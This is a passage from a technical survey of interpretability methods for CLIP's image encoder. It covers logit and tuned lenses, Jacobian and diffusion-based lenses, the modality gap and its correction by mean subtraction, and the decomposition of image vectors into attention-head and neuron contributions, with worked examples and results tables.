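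Averaging the confidence scores of several layers sometimes helped a lot. Meza De la Jara and colleagues used unlabelled ImageNet images to choose the layers, always including the last one. They measured how many unfamiliar images the detector wrongly accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| CLIP image encoder | Last layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 45.61% | 29.01% |
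| ViT-B/16 | 42.27% | 30.70% |
| ViT-L/14 | 37.16% | 37.09% |

Earlier layers of the two smaller models evidently contain useful information that remains after the final projection, though not necessarily the identity of the object. With ViT-B/16, the error on textures fell from 57.34% to 25.51%, while on SUN, one of the scene collections, it rose from 37.41% to 45.58%. The selected layers may be sensitive to surface patterns that separate only some collections from ImageNet.

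### How much a trained exit recovers

A poor lens reading could mean that the layer lacks the information or that the final projection cannot read it. Trained readouts help distinguish these cases. In *T-GEMS*, Presta, Stefanski and colleagues (2026) wanted to shorten CLIP's image encoder by stopping at an intermediate layer. At each layer, they averaged all the tokens and classified images from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories (10% chance accuracy).

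Their simplest method compared each image with 100 examples per category from the same layer, using cosine similarity. Another method trained a small nonlinear network to carry the averaged state to the text vector of the correct category. On ViT-B/32 they obtained these accuracies from 1,000 test images:

| After layer | Comparison with example images | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 46% |
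| 4 | 37% | 56% |
| 6 | 50% | 76% |
| 8 | 62% | 84% |
| 10 | 76% | 91% |
| 12 | 76% | 91% |

The complete CLIP model reached 91.3% without training on CIFAR-10. A trained exit at layer 10 already matched this accuracy, and much of the information was present at layer 6. Presta and colleagues did not apply CLIP's own untrained projection to intermediate layers, so the figures show how much information a logit lens might miss but do not measure how much it actually misses.

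The trained network's success is also weak evidence that intermediate states resemble text vectors. The network learned from labelled images to move ten categories towards ten fixed points, and ten random points could have served as targets too. Its accuracy shows how well it can separate the categories, but the network may create some of that separation itself. For ViT-L/14, the paper lists only twelve exits, although the encoder has 24 layers. The last exit reached 83%, against 96.2% for the complete model, which suggests that the exits stop halfway through the encoder.

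Another kind of test maps individual directions, rather than whole hidden states, into the joint space. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. One researcher informally tried to name such features in CLIP by mapping each direction directly into the joint space and comparing it with text vectors for the ImageNet categories. The names did not explain the features well, whether the researcher used the autoencoder's input directions or its output directions. Shifting the output directions by the autoencoder's bias vector did not help.

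This was less than a day's work, and it might fail even if the layers share coordinates, because a feature is only one part of a state, while the final normalisation and the comparison with text vectors are meant for complete states. A better test would add the feature to an average image state and record which words' scores rise the most.

### Patch tokens and unusually large norms

In CLIP's last attention block, and leaving out the division into heads, the class token receives this sum from the patches:

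$$\sum_i a_i\, W_O W_V\, \mathrm{LN}(h_i)$$

where $h_i$ is the state of patch $i$, $a_i$ is its attention weight, $W_V$ produces its value vector, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream. The model thus transforms a patch state with two matrices before it adds any of it to the class token. A lens that applies the final projection directly to $h_i$ skips this transformation.

The last layer also updates the patch tokens, but no later step uses these updates, so the loss cannot correct them if they are unreadable. They may still be readable, because the same weights process every position, and many patch tokens were readable in the classifiers that Vilas and colleagues studied. Researchers have to check this for each CLIP model.

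Another problem is that large vision transformers often develop a few patch tokens with very large norms, typically over plain background. These tokens tend to hold information about the whole image rather than their own patch. The final layer normalisation removes differences in norm, so the lens treats them like any other token. A map of the resulting labels can therefore show "dog" over an empty patch of sky when the dog is elsewhere in the image.

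Averaging the patches does not necessarily solve this. Suppose that 48 patch states have length 1 and point in a direction that stands for "dog", while one has length 100 and points at right angles to it. The plain average has a cosine of only 0.43 with the "dog" direction:

$$\frac{48}{\sqrt{48^2+100^2}} = 0.43$$

If each patch state is first scaled to length 1, the cosine rises above 0.99. Researchers should therefore state whether they normalise before or after averaging, and repeat the analysis without the patches that have the largest norms.

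Layer normalisation's ability to correct a large norm also depends on which entries cause it. *LatentLens* found that image tokens inside language models often had norms ten to a hundred times those of text tokens. In the tokens with the largest norms, nearly all entries were larger, which layer normalisation can undo by dividing. In Pythia 12B, by contrast, Belrose and colleagues found that two entries dominated the variation in the hidden states. Normalisation handles such entries badly because they shrink all the others. For example, if a state has 767 entries of size 1 with mixed signs and a single entry of 100, the standard deviation is about 3.7, and the ordinary entries shrink to 0.27. A lens can then produce bad results because one entry is much larger than it would be at the last layer.

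### The modality gap and words that rank high on every image

In CLIP's joint space, image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. A photograph of a dog usually has a higher cosine similarity with a photograph of a bus than with the caption "a dog". CLIP can still match images to captions because matching depends only on the differences between image-caption cosines.

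The lens can run into trouble here. Let $d$ be the average of the projected image states, and let $a_i$ be the part that is particular to image $i$. The projected state is then $z_i = d + a_i$, and its dot product with the text vector of word $k$ is

$$z_i\cdot t_k = d\cdot t_k + a_i\cdot t_k$$

The term $d\cdot t_k$ is the same for every image, so it does not affect how images rank for a given word. But the lens ranks words for a single image, and the term differs from word to word, so a word with a large $d\cdot t_k$ has an advantage regardless of what the image shows.

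The distance between the two regions does not itself affect the ranking of words. If all text vectors share an offset $e$, so that $t_k = e + b_k$, the constant score becomes $d\cdot e + d\cdot b_k$. The first term is the same for all words, so only differences between words in the direction of $d$ change the ranking. At the last layer, CLIP's loss discourages large differences of this kind among captions, because they would make the model choose the same caption for many images. The loss does not constrain the projected states of earlier layers in this way.

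Belrose and colleagues measured a similar bias in language models. They averaged the logit lens's token probabilities over a large body of text and compared them with the model's average final output. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback-Leibler divergence. By comparison, the average final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

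A simple correction is to subtract each word's mean score over a set of images. Consider three photographs and three words, with these invented scores:

| | "dog" | "bus" | "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photograph | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| bus photograph | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| snow photograph | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| mean | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

"Snow" ranks first every time, so only one photograph gets the right word. Subtracting the means gives:

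| | "dog" | "bus" | "snow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photograph | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| bus photograph | −0.02 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| snow photograph | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.03 |

Now all three are right. The corrected scores are relative to the average image, so they depend on which images are averaged. If every image in the set were the same dog photograph, that photograph would score zero for every word after the subtraction. The set should be varied, separate from the test images, and the same for all layers.

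Subtracting the mean no longer removes the offset exactly once the lens has divided each projected state by its length, because the offset then adds $d\cdot t_k/\lVert z_i\rVert$ to the cosine, and this amount depends on the image. Suppose two images have projected states of length 4 and 5, and $d\cdot t_k$ is 1.0 for one word and 0.6 for another. The offset adds 0.25 and 0.20 to the first word's cosines, and 0.15 and 0.12 to the second's. Subtracting the means, 0.225 and 0.135, leaves 0.025 for the first word and 0.015 for the second in the image with the shorter vector, so the offset still raises the first word's score by 0.01 relative to the second's.

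Subtracting the means from the dot products before dividing by the length avoids this error, since the division cannot change the ranking of words for a given image. The correction is still incomplete, because the final layer normalisation comes before both steps and rescales each hidden state separately. An offset that is constant in the residual stream therefore varies between images in the joint space.

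### The tuned lens

Mean subtraction changes only the scores. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues developed for language models, changes the hidden state before the readout:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ together form the translator for layer $\ell$. The vector stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, where the logit lens assumes they add nothing. The matrix converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ into those of the last layer. Belrose and colleagues start every translator as the identity, which leaves the state unchanged, and train it to minimise

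$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{final}}\,\|\,p_\ell\big)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model's final distribution over tokens and $p_\ell$ is the lens's distribution. This requires text but no labels. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better across the models they tested. A translator for one layer usually also worked on nearby layers with a modest loss, and the loss was smaller where the hidden states of the two layers varied in similar ways (a rank correlation of −0.78).

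For CLIP, one would replace $W_U$ with the final projection and train the translator to bring each intermediate state close to the image's final vector:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \sum_i \left(1 - \frac{\hat z_{\ell,i}\cdot z_{L,i}}{\lVert \hat z_{\ell,i}\rVert\,\lVert z_{L,i}\rVert}\right), \qquad \hat z_{\ell,i} = \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_{\ell,i} + b_\ell)\,W$$

Here $z_{L,i}$ is the complete encoder's output for image $i$. No candidate list enters the training, so the researcher can choose the words afterwards.

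Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's own output does not reward a translator for learning more than the model has learned. This is an advantage over a probe trained on labels, but the translator can still learn shortcuts that the model does not use. If CLIP's final output places most pictures with a large blue area near "boat", a translator at layer 2 can map blue to "boat", even if CLIP recognises boats much later and from their shape. The lens would then appear to show that CLIP recognises boats early, although the link between blue and "boat" was in the translator.

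In CLIP, a translator can also have far more parameters than a linear probe. On ViT-B/32, a translator has 590,592 parameters and a linear probe for ten categories has 7,690, so a translator trained on a few thousand images could fit them closely and do poorly on others. For the largest GPT-2, by contrast, the translator is the more restricted choice, because its matrix has 2.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have about 80 million.

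Two checks would make a tuned lens for CLIP more convincing. The first is to train it without any pictures of dogs and then test it on dogs, which would show whether it had learned a general change of coordinates. The second is to remove directions that strongly affect the lens and see whether the model's output changes too. Belrose and colleagues used this second check and found that these directions tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model.

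### Separate decoders for groups of layers

Cascade-CLIP, which had the best scores in the segmentation table above, gives its readout far more freedom. It divides the image encoder into stages and combines the patch states within each stage as a weighted sum. If a stage has $n$ layers, the initial weight of its $l$-th layer is

$$w_l = \exp\left(-\frac{(n-l+1)^2}{2}\right)$$

The last layer of the stage starts with a weight of 0.61, the one before it 0.14, and the one before that 0.01, and training can then adjust these weights. Each stage has its own decoder and its own linear transformation of the text vectors. Each decoder produces one map per category, and the method adds up the maps from all stages. Li and colleagues left out the shallowest layers because those layers contain little information about meaning.

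The decoders learn from pixel labels and contain several attention layers, so they can do much of the recognition themselves. Training also inserts learned tokens into every layer of the encoder, which changes the intermediate states. Li and colleagues report that the layers became much more similar as a result. The gain of 4.8 points on the unseen categories of Pascal VOC is good evidence that intermediate layers are useful for segmentation, but we cannot infer from it what an intermediate CLIP state contains before this training.

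### The Jacobian lens

A translator can also be calculated from the model's own later layers. Gurnee and colleagues did this for language models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how each entry of the final state changes when one makes a small change to each entry of an earlier state. In simplified form, the lens averages this matrix over $M$ inputs and applies it before the readout:

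$$\bar J_\ell = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\partial h_L^{(m)}}{\partial h_\ell^{(m)}}, \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(\bar J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U$$

In a language model, the average also includes effects on later words. For CLIP, one could calculate the derivative of the image vector with respect to a patch token, which would include the patch token's effect on the class token through later attention layers.

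If the later layers only rotate a state, the Jacobian is that rotation and the lens corrects for it. If they compute $2h+3$ from a single number $h$, the Jacobian is 2 and the lens omits the constant 3. Subtracting each word's mean can make up for such constants. When the later layers are strongly nonlinear, averaging the Jacobian over inputs can cancel their effect entirely. For example, if they compute $h^2$, and $h$ is 1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, the derivatives 2 and −2 average to zero. The lens then returns zero, even though the output depends on $h$.

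*Reading and editing the visual workspace of a vision-language model*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, applied this method to the 24-layer CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, which passes CLIP's patch features to a language model. The post averaged the Jacobians over 144 images and ranked 45 candidate words. Individual patches showed no usable signal. When the post averaged the patches and subtracted each word's mean score, the correct words began to rank high at about layer 10, a relative depth of about 0.4.

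Averaging patches can help just by reducing noise. LLaVA uses 576 patches, and if their errors were independent, averaging would shrink the error by a factor of 24. Neighbouring patches share much of their content, so the real gain must be smaller. Averaging also discards the object's location, which is often the reason for reading patches.

The post reports that a naive projection of the intermediate states performed at chance. This does not show that CLIP's own projection fails, because the candidate words came from LLaVA's vocabulary and the experiment did not compare the states with vectors from CLIP's text encoder. A fair comparison would apply the final projection and an averaged Jacobian to the same class-token states and compare both results with the same CLIP text vectors.

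The Jacobian lens has little opportunity to learn the answers itself, because it uses no labels and its matrix comes from the model's derivatives rather than from training for accuracy. The choice of images still affects the average, so it is encouraging that words also ranked near the top for categories absent from the images used to build the lens. The lens for layer 22 read states from layer 8 nearly as well as layer 8's own lens did, and the author concludes that a shared signal is present early. This result is harder to interpret because the post places the start of a clear signal at about layer 10, so there may have been little for either lens to read at layer 8. The author is hesitant to claim a general channel for words in CLIP, which seems right with 144 images and 45 words.

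### Comparing states with other states

*LatentLens* uses a stored pool of text states, so it needs no final readout. The study also provides the clearest evidence against assuming that a tuned lens will improve on a logit lens. The researchers trained translators on about 1.15 million image tokens from 2,000 pictures, then asked GPT-5 whether any of the top five words for a patch related to the image. The table gives the percentage of patches with at least one such word, averaged over layers.

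| Language model and image encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1 | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8 | 7.4 | 74.3 |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3 | 25.2 | 72.3 |

The tuned lens did worse than the logit lens in three of the four models. With OLMo-7B it helped in early layers, but in layers 24 to 31 it scored 31 to 44 points below the logit lens. A likely reason is that its translators are trained to reproduce the model's predictions at image tokens. The model's own training loss uses only its predictions of the caption's words, so its predictions at image tokens may not describe anything in the picture. The same could happen in CLIP if someone trained translators on the final states of patch tokens.

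LatentLens has no translator and learns nothing from labels, but it has many chances to succeed, because its pool comes from nearly three million phrases and GPT-5 accepts a patch if just one of five words is suitable. In one of the study's control experiments, the component that links CLIP to OLMo-7B had trained on only 800 examples, and GPT-5 still accepted about 12% of patches. In another, that component had learned only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, and GPT-5 accepted about 38%, mostly because of generic words such as "upper" and "background". The fully trained captioning system reached 72.3%, well above both controls, so LatentLens does find much that the other lenses miss, but zero is not the right baseline for that figure.

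This method cannot be applied directly to CLIP because the hidden layers of its image and text encoders differ in width, so one cannot compute the cosine similarity between an intermediate image state and an intermediate text state. A researcher could instead store one layer's image states for a large set of captioned photographs, then describe a new image using the captions of its nearest neighbours. *T-GEMS* does a small version of this by comparing images with example images. Its accuracy at layer 6 is 50%, against 76% for the trained network, which suggests that plain cosine similarity would still miss much of the information in the layer.

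## Reading the contribution of each layer and attention head

A logit lens reads a complete hidden state, which by layer 20 contains the additions of all 20 layers. If "dog" ranks first there, we still don't know which layer supplied the information, or whether most of it came from a single attention head. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) separates these contributions by writing CLIP's image vector as a sum with terms for individual blocks, attention heads and image positions. Each term lies in the joint space, so researchers can compare it with text vectors.

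### From the residual sum to heads and patches

Let $h_0$ be the class token's starting vector and $h_L$ its final state, and let $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ be what the attention block and the MLP block of layer $\ell$ add to the class token. Because the final state is the starting vector plus all these additions, multiplying it by the final projection $W$ would give the image vector as a sum if there were no final layer normalisation:

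$$h_L W = h_0 W + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(a_\ell W + m_\ell W)$$

The term $a_\ell W$ is the direct contribution of the attention block in layer $\ell$. It leaves out the block's indirect effects, which are the changes it causes in what later blocks add.

To include the layer normalisation, Gandelsman and colleagues first run the image through the whole encoder and record the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the final state. For that image these are now fixed numbers, and the image vector is

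$$z = \left(\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\odot h_L\right)W + \left(\beta - \frac{\mu\gamma}{\sigma}\right)W$$

The first part still splits exactly into one term per block. The second part belongs to no single block, so Gandelsman and colleagues divide it equally among the attention terms. This adds the same vector to each of those terms, which changes a head's score for "dog" but not the difference between two heads' scores. Because $\sigma$ depends on all the blocks, the sum is exact for the run in which $\sigma$ was computed but would not be exact for a run with a block missing.

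The decomposition is closely related to the logit lens. If the lens used the final state's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ at every layer, the change in its output across a layer would equal that layer's direct contribution.

An attention block's output is also a sum, over its heads and over the positions from which each head collects information:

$$a_\ell = \sum_{j}\sum_{i}\alpha_i^{\ell,j}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\ell})\,W_{VO}^{\ell,j}$$

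Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the state at position $i$ entering layer $\ell$, $\alpha_i^{\ell,j}$ is the attention weight from the class token to that position in head $j$, and $W_{VO}^{\ell,j}$ combines the head's value and output matrices. ViT-L/14 has 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions, so there are 98,688 terms. Summing the terms over positions gives one vector per head, and summing them over layers and heads gives one vector per position.

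The vectors for positions include the effect of the value and output matrices, which a lens applied directly to patch tokens omits. But they do not fully isolate individual image patches, because by a late layer attention has mixed information from other patches into each patch token.

### How an early layer can matter without a direct contribution

Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and the final projection computes a "dog" score of $x + 0.01y$. Layer 1 detects fur and adds 2 to $y$. A head in layer 2 then adds half of $y$ to $x$.

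| | Added to $(x, y)$ | State afterwards | Lens score for "dog" | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Head in layer 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 1.02 | 1.00 |

Subtracting layer 1's direct contribution from the output lowers the score from 1.02 to 1.00. But if layer 1 never runs, the head reads $y=0$ and adds nothing, so the score falls to 0. Layer 1 thus has a direct effect of 0.02 and an indirect effect of 1.00. A linear probe trained on the state after layer 1 could easily detect the fur from $y$, even though the lens gives "dog" a score of only 0.02.

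### Most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues measured direct effects by mean-ablation, replacing a component's contribution with its average over ImageNet's validation set. They then measured how well the altered image vectors matched the correct category names. Later layers still received the original states, so indirect effects did not change.

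They used three models from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, trained on a public collection of images and captions called LAION-2B. Replacing the direct contributions of all the MLP blocks at once had little effect on accuracy:

| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.22% | 75.25% | 77.95% |
| MLP contributions averaged | 67.04% | 74.12% | 76.30% |

Averaging the direct contributions of every attention block except the last four also changed accuracy very little, but averaging the last four as well reduced it drastically. In ViT-L/14, these four layers begin at a relative depth of about 0.83. Averaging what the class token adds by attending to itself lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point in each model.

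The trained exits in *T-GEMS* reached 76% on CIFAR-10 halfway through ViT-B/32, so CLIP's layers before the last four clearly contain information useful for recognising objects. Most of that information has not yet reached the class token in directions that the final projection maps to the right words. Logit-lens readings at intermediate depths are therefore likely to be weak, although the lens can still rank candidates correctly from small differences.

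### Finding text labels for a head

TextSpan, the algorithm that Gandelsman and colleagues use to label heads, needs a set of images and a pool of descriptions. They asked ChatGPT for general descriptions of images and for more examples of patterns such as colours and letters, which gave them 3,498 sentences. For one head, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It collects the head's direct contribution for every image, and projects all the text vectors onto the space that these contributions span.
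2. It computes the dot product of each description with each contribution, and selects the description whose dot products vary most from image to image.
3. It removes the selected direction from the head's contributions and from all the text vectors, and returns to step 2 until it has enough descriptions.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images have dot products of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 with "red", and 1.2 with "a photo" every time. "A photo" has the higher average but a variance of zero, so TextSpan selects "red". Constant offsets, including those behind the modality gap, therefore do not determine the labels. TextSpan then removes the "red" direction, which makes it less likely to select "crimson" next.

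Gandelsman and colleagues labelled all 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14. They number layers from 0, so layer 23 is the last. The top descriptions for head 1 of layer 22 are "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval", which all concern shape. Those for head 11 of layer 21 are of photographs taken in the Arizona desert, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. Head 2 of layer 22 also concerns location, but its descriptions are of kinds of places, such as a subway station or a home interior. One head's top five descriptions are all single letters, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) cites another study that found letter-reading heads in late layers.

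Many heads have no clear role. The list for head 10 of layer 20 contains a bowl, a bottle, a laptop, "Nostalgic pathways" and "Reflective ocean view". Such a head may have no single function, or it may have one that no sentence in the pool describes. Its output may also make sense only in combination with that of other heads.

To check how much the descriptions capture, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each head's output with its projection onto 60 selected text directions and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the complete model. This is less impressive than it sounds because ViT-L/14 divides 1,024 numbers among 16 heads. Apart from constant terms, each head can therefore write in at most 64 independent directions, and any 60 of them would cover most of its output. A more informative result is that the ChatGPT sentences gave higher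 accuracy than common English words or random directions for every number of directions tested, from 10 to 60.

### Tests of the head labels

Gandelsman and colleagues tested the location labels on Waterbirds, a dataset that combines photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify water birds on land and land birds on water. The researchers used the TextSpan descriptions to pick out the heads that seemed to specialise in locations, then averaged those heads' direct contributions. For comparison, they did the same with ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The table gives the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

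| | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Best random trial | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads averaged | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels did better than the best of five random trials in all three models, which is a stricter baseline than a single random trial. However, the best random trial also achieved ten of the 25 points gained by ViT-L/14. The experiment supports the broad label "location" for these heads as a group, but it does not test whether a particular direction represents Cyprus.

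In the segmentation experiment, Gandelsman and colleagues computed the dot product of each position's vector with the embedding of "An image of a {class}", subtracted the average map over all ImageNet classes, and marked the positions above a threshold as the object. On 4,276 images with outlined objects, this classified 75.21% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.27% for GradCAM, the best earlier method in the comparison, and 65.67% for the attention weights alone. The vectors locate objects fairly well, although this experiment did not intervene in the model.

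In *Pruning the Paradox*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested TextSpan labels in six CLIP-like models. They asked ChatGPT to name the property shared by a head's top five descriptions, and three language models then judged whether each description fitted that name. A head counted as consistent if all three models accepted all five descriptions, and inconsistent if they agreed on at most one. Madasu and colleagues then set the attention weights of one group of heads to zero and measured accuracy.

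| Model and training data | Dataset | Unchanged | Without consistent heads | Without inconsistent heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | CIFAR-10 | 78.10% | 63.93% | 76.44% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | Food-101 | 88.73% | 76.35% | 87.36% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | CIFAR-10 | 82.82% | 78.91% | 75.38% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | Food-101 | 86.63% | 67.54% | 81.4% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | CIFAR-10 | 86.94% | 86.29% | 85.97% |
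| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | Food-101 | 93.07% | 90.75% | 92.79% |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that consistent heads matter more than inconsistent ones. This holds for all six models on Food-101 and CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 three of the six lost more accuracy without the inconsistent heads. A head can also be important even if its label is wrong. Country-211, where the model has to name the country in which a photograph was taken, provides better evidence that the labels mean something. Removing the consistent heads of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on this task and only 0.7 on CIFAR-10, as we would expect if many of those heads concern places.

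### Second-order effects of neurons

Gandelsman and colleagues had found that the MLP blocks have almost no direct effect, but the blocks could still matter through later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed one such route. An MLP neuron is one entry of the vector between the block's two matrices. When neuron $n$ has the activation $p_i$ at position $i$, it adds $p_i w_n$ to the residual stream there, where $w_n$ is a fixed vector. Later attention heads can carry this addition to the class token. Leaving out the layer normalisations, the neuron's second-order effect is

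$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\sum_j\sum_i \left(p_i\,\alpha_i^{\ell',j}\right)\left(w_n\,W_{VO}^{\ell',j}\,W\right)$$

The first bracket depends on the image, and the second contains only weights. If layer 1 in the fur example were a neuron, its second-order effect would be 1.00, compared with a direct effect of 0.02. The logit lens cannot isolate this route, because it reads only what has already reached the class token. The formula omits routes through more than one later block, as well as any influence the neuron has on where later heads attend.

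In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, second-order effects were largest for neurons in layers 8 to 10 (numbered from 0 to 11), just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a substantial effect on fewer than 2% of images. Replacing the second-order effects of all layer 9 neurons with their averages lowered ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%, while replacing the neurons' activations with their averages as the model ran left it at 52.3%. The researchers attribute this difference to self-repair, in which other parts of the model compensate for a missing component. The 52.3% figure better estimates CLIP's accuracy without these neurons, while the 29.6% figure shows how much the final image vector depends on their second-order effects.

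A neuron in layer 9 can act through 24 later heads, and each head turns $w_n$ into a different vector. But when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each neuron's effect with a single direction, scaled for each image, accuracy hardly changed. They then approximated this direction as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. The top words for one neuron were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet", and the images on which it had the largest effect showed cars and boats. A logit lens that returned only "yacht" would not show that the neuron also responds to cars.

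They tested the labels by changing the input. To make CLIP mistake a dog for a deer, they found neurons that push the image vector from "dog" towards "deer" and collected words from their labels. They then had a language model and an image generator produce pictures of dogs that included the things those words named. On average, 22.7 of 100 pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons and 3.3 when they were the words closest to the difference between "deer" and "dog". For the other four pairs of categories, between 5.3 and 8.0 pictures per 100 fooled CLIP. These rates are low but higher than those of every alternative method, so the labels contain some information about CLIP's mistakes that its text vectors alone do not.

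The method needs modification for CLIP's ResNet versions, which apply a ReLU after every residual addition, replacing negative numbers with zero. If the stream holds 1 and a block adds −3, the result is 0, and there is no natural way to divide it between them. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore decomposes only the last step, in which attention pooling combines the outputs of the final convolutional block. Each term in the decomposition corresponds to a pair of one neuron and one pooling head.

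Bu and Gandelsman found that replacing each pair's contribution with a single direction left accuracy unchanged at 70.7%, while doing so for whole neurons reduced it to 66.9%. The result for pairs follows from their equation, since the image affects only the number that multiplies a fixed row of weights. Their finding about sparsity is more substantial, as averaging 80% of the pairs lowered accuracy by only about five points. Some pairs are also more specific than their neurons. For example, one pair from a general butterfly neuron is specific to butterfly patterns on clothing. The averaging experiment tests which pairs matter, while the evidence for the text labels comes mainly from segmentation, where they improved the overlap score by 15% relative to earlier training-free methods for these models.

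### Vision transformers without a text encoder

DINO and DINOv2, two vision transformers trained without labels or captions, have no words with which to compare a hidden state. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, dealt with this by translating the contributions of individual components into CLIP's joint space. An algorithm first works backwards from the model's output through every linear operation and collects the direct contributions $c_1,\dots,c_N$. A linear map $f_i$ for each component then learns to minimise

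$$1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)+\lambda\sum_i\lVert f_i^{T}f_i-I\rVert$$

averaged over images, where $z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}$ is CLIP's vector for the same image. The second part encourages each map to behave like a rotation. Without it, a map could magnify a minor feature of a component until it looked like the main one.

The researchers could check the translation on DeiT because this vision transformer has its own ImageNet class matrix. They used that matrix to find the ten class names that best described each component, then labelled the components again through CLIP. On average, 18.5% of the names matched exactly, compared with 15.5% without the rotation penalty and 8% with one shared map. Some of the remaining names were near misses, but individual labels obtained this way are unreliable.

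Broader categories worked better. Balasubramanian and colleagues scored each component for features such as colour and location, and averaged the ten that were most specific to location. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose in all six models, for example from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT. Some of the gain may not depend on the scores, since the best random trial in the earlier experiment helped ViT-L/14 a lot.

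Removing direct contributions layer by layer, starting from the last layer, soon reduced CLIP and DINOv2 to zero accuracy on ImageNet. The four models trained on ImageNet reached zero only after the direct contributions of more than half their layers were removed. Therefore, not all vision transformers concentrate their direct effects in the last few layers.

### The Diffusion Steering Lens

All of these labels depend on a pool of words or sentences, but an image generator that accepts CLIP vectors can show a contribution as a picture. In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) first applied the existing Diffusion Lens to the 48-layer image encoder of the Kandinsky 2.2 generator. Pictures decoded from the whole residual stream began to resemble the input at about layer 30, but the outputs of many individual heads decoded to pictures that resembled each other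 and had little to do with the input.

Their Diffusion Steering Lens gives the generator a complete image vector in which one head's contribution is greatly exaggerated. It runs the encoder on the real image and on random noise. If $x$ is the head's output for the image and $x^*$ its output for the noise, the method replaces $x^*$ in the noise run with

$$x_{\mathrm{new}} = x^* + 100\,(x-x^*)$$

It keeps the outputs of all later heads and MLP blocks fixed at their values from the noise run, so the change can reach the image vector only through the direct path. The generator then turns that vector into a picture.

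Takatsuki and colleagues tested the pictures by switching off heads. Switching off heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the image vector more. This relationship was weaker for the ordinary Diffusion Lens. In another test, they pasted an object such as a flower onto a photograph and used a vision-language model to find the heads whose pictures showed it. Switching off those heads moved the image vector further back towards that of the original photograph than switching off random heads did. This is good evidence that the pictures identify relevant heads, although the study used only eight ImageNet photographs. The details of a picture are less trustworthy, because the generator can invent them and multiplying a contribution by 100 may change its content.

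### Labels from the weights alone

TextSpan describes what a head contributed to a particular set of images, so a head for underwater scenes might go unnoticed in a set without any. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, avoid this problem by labelling the weights. Their method, SITH, factorises each head's value-output matrix by singular value decomposition:

$$W_{VO} = U\Sigma V^{T}$$

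Each column of $U$ is a direction the head reads from, the matching column of $V$ is the direction it writes to, and the singular value in $\Sigma$ is the strength of the connection. The method multiplies the writing directions by the final projection and describes each resulting vector as a positively weighted sum of a few text vectors. It selects the texts one at a time, favouring texts that account for the remaining part of the vector and resemble those already selected.

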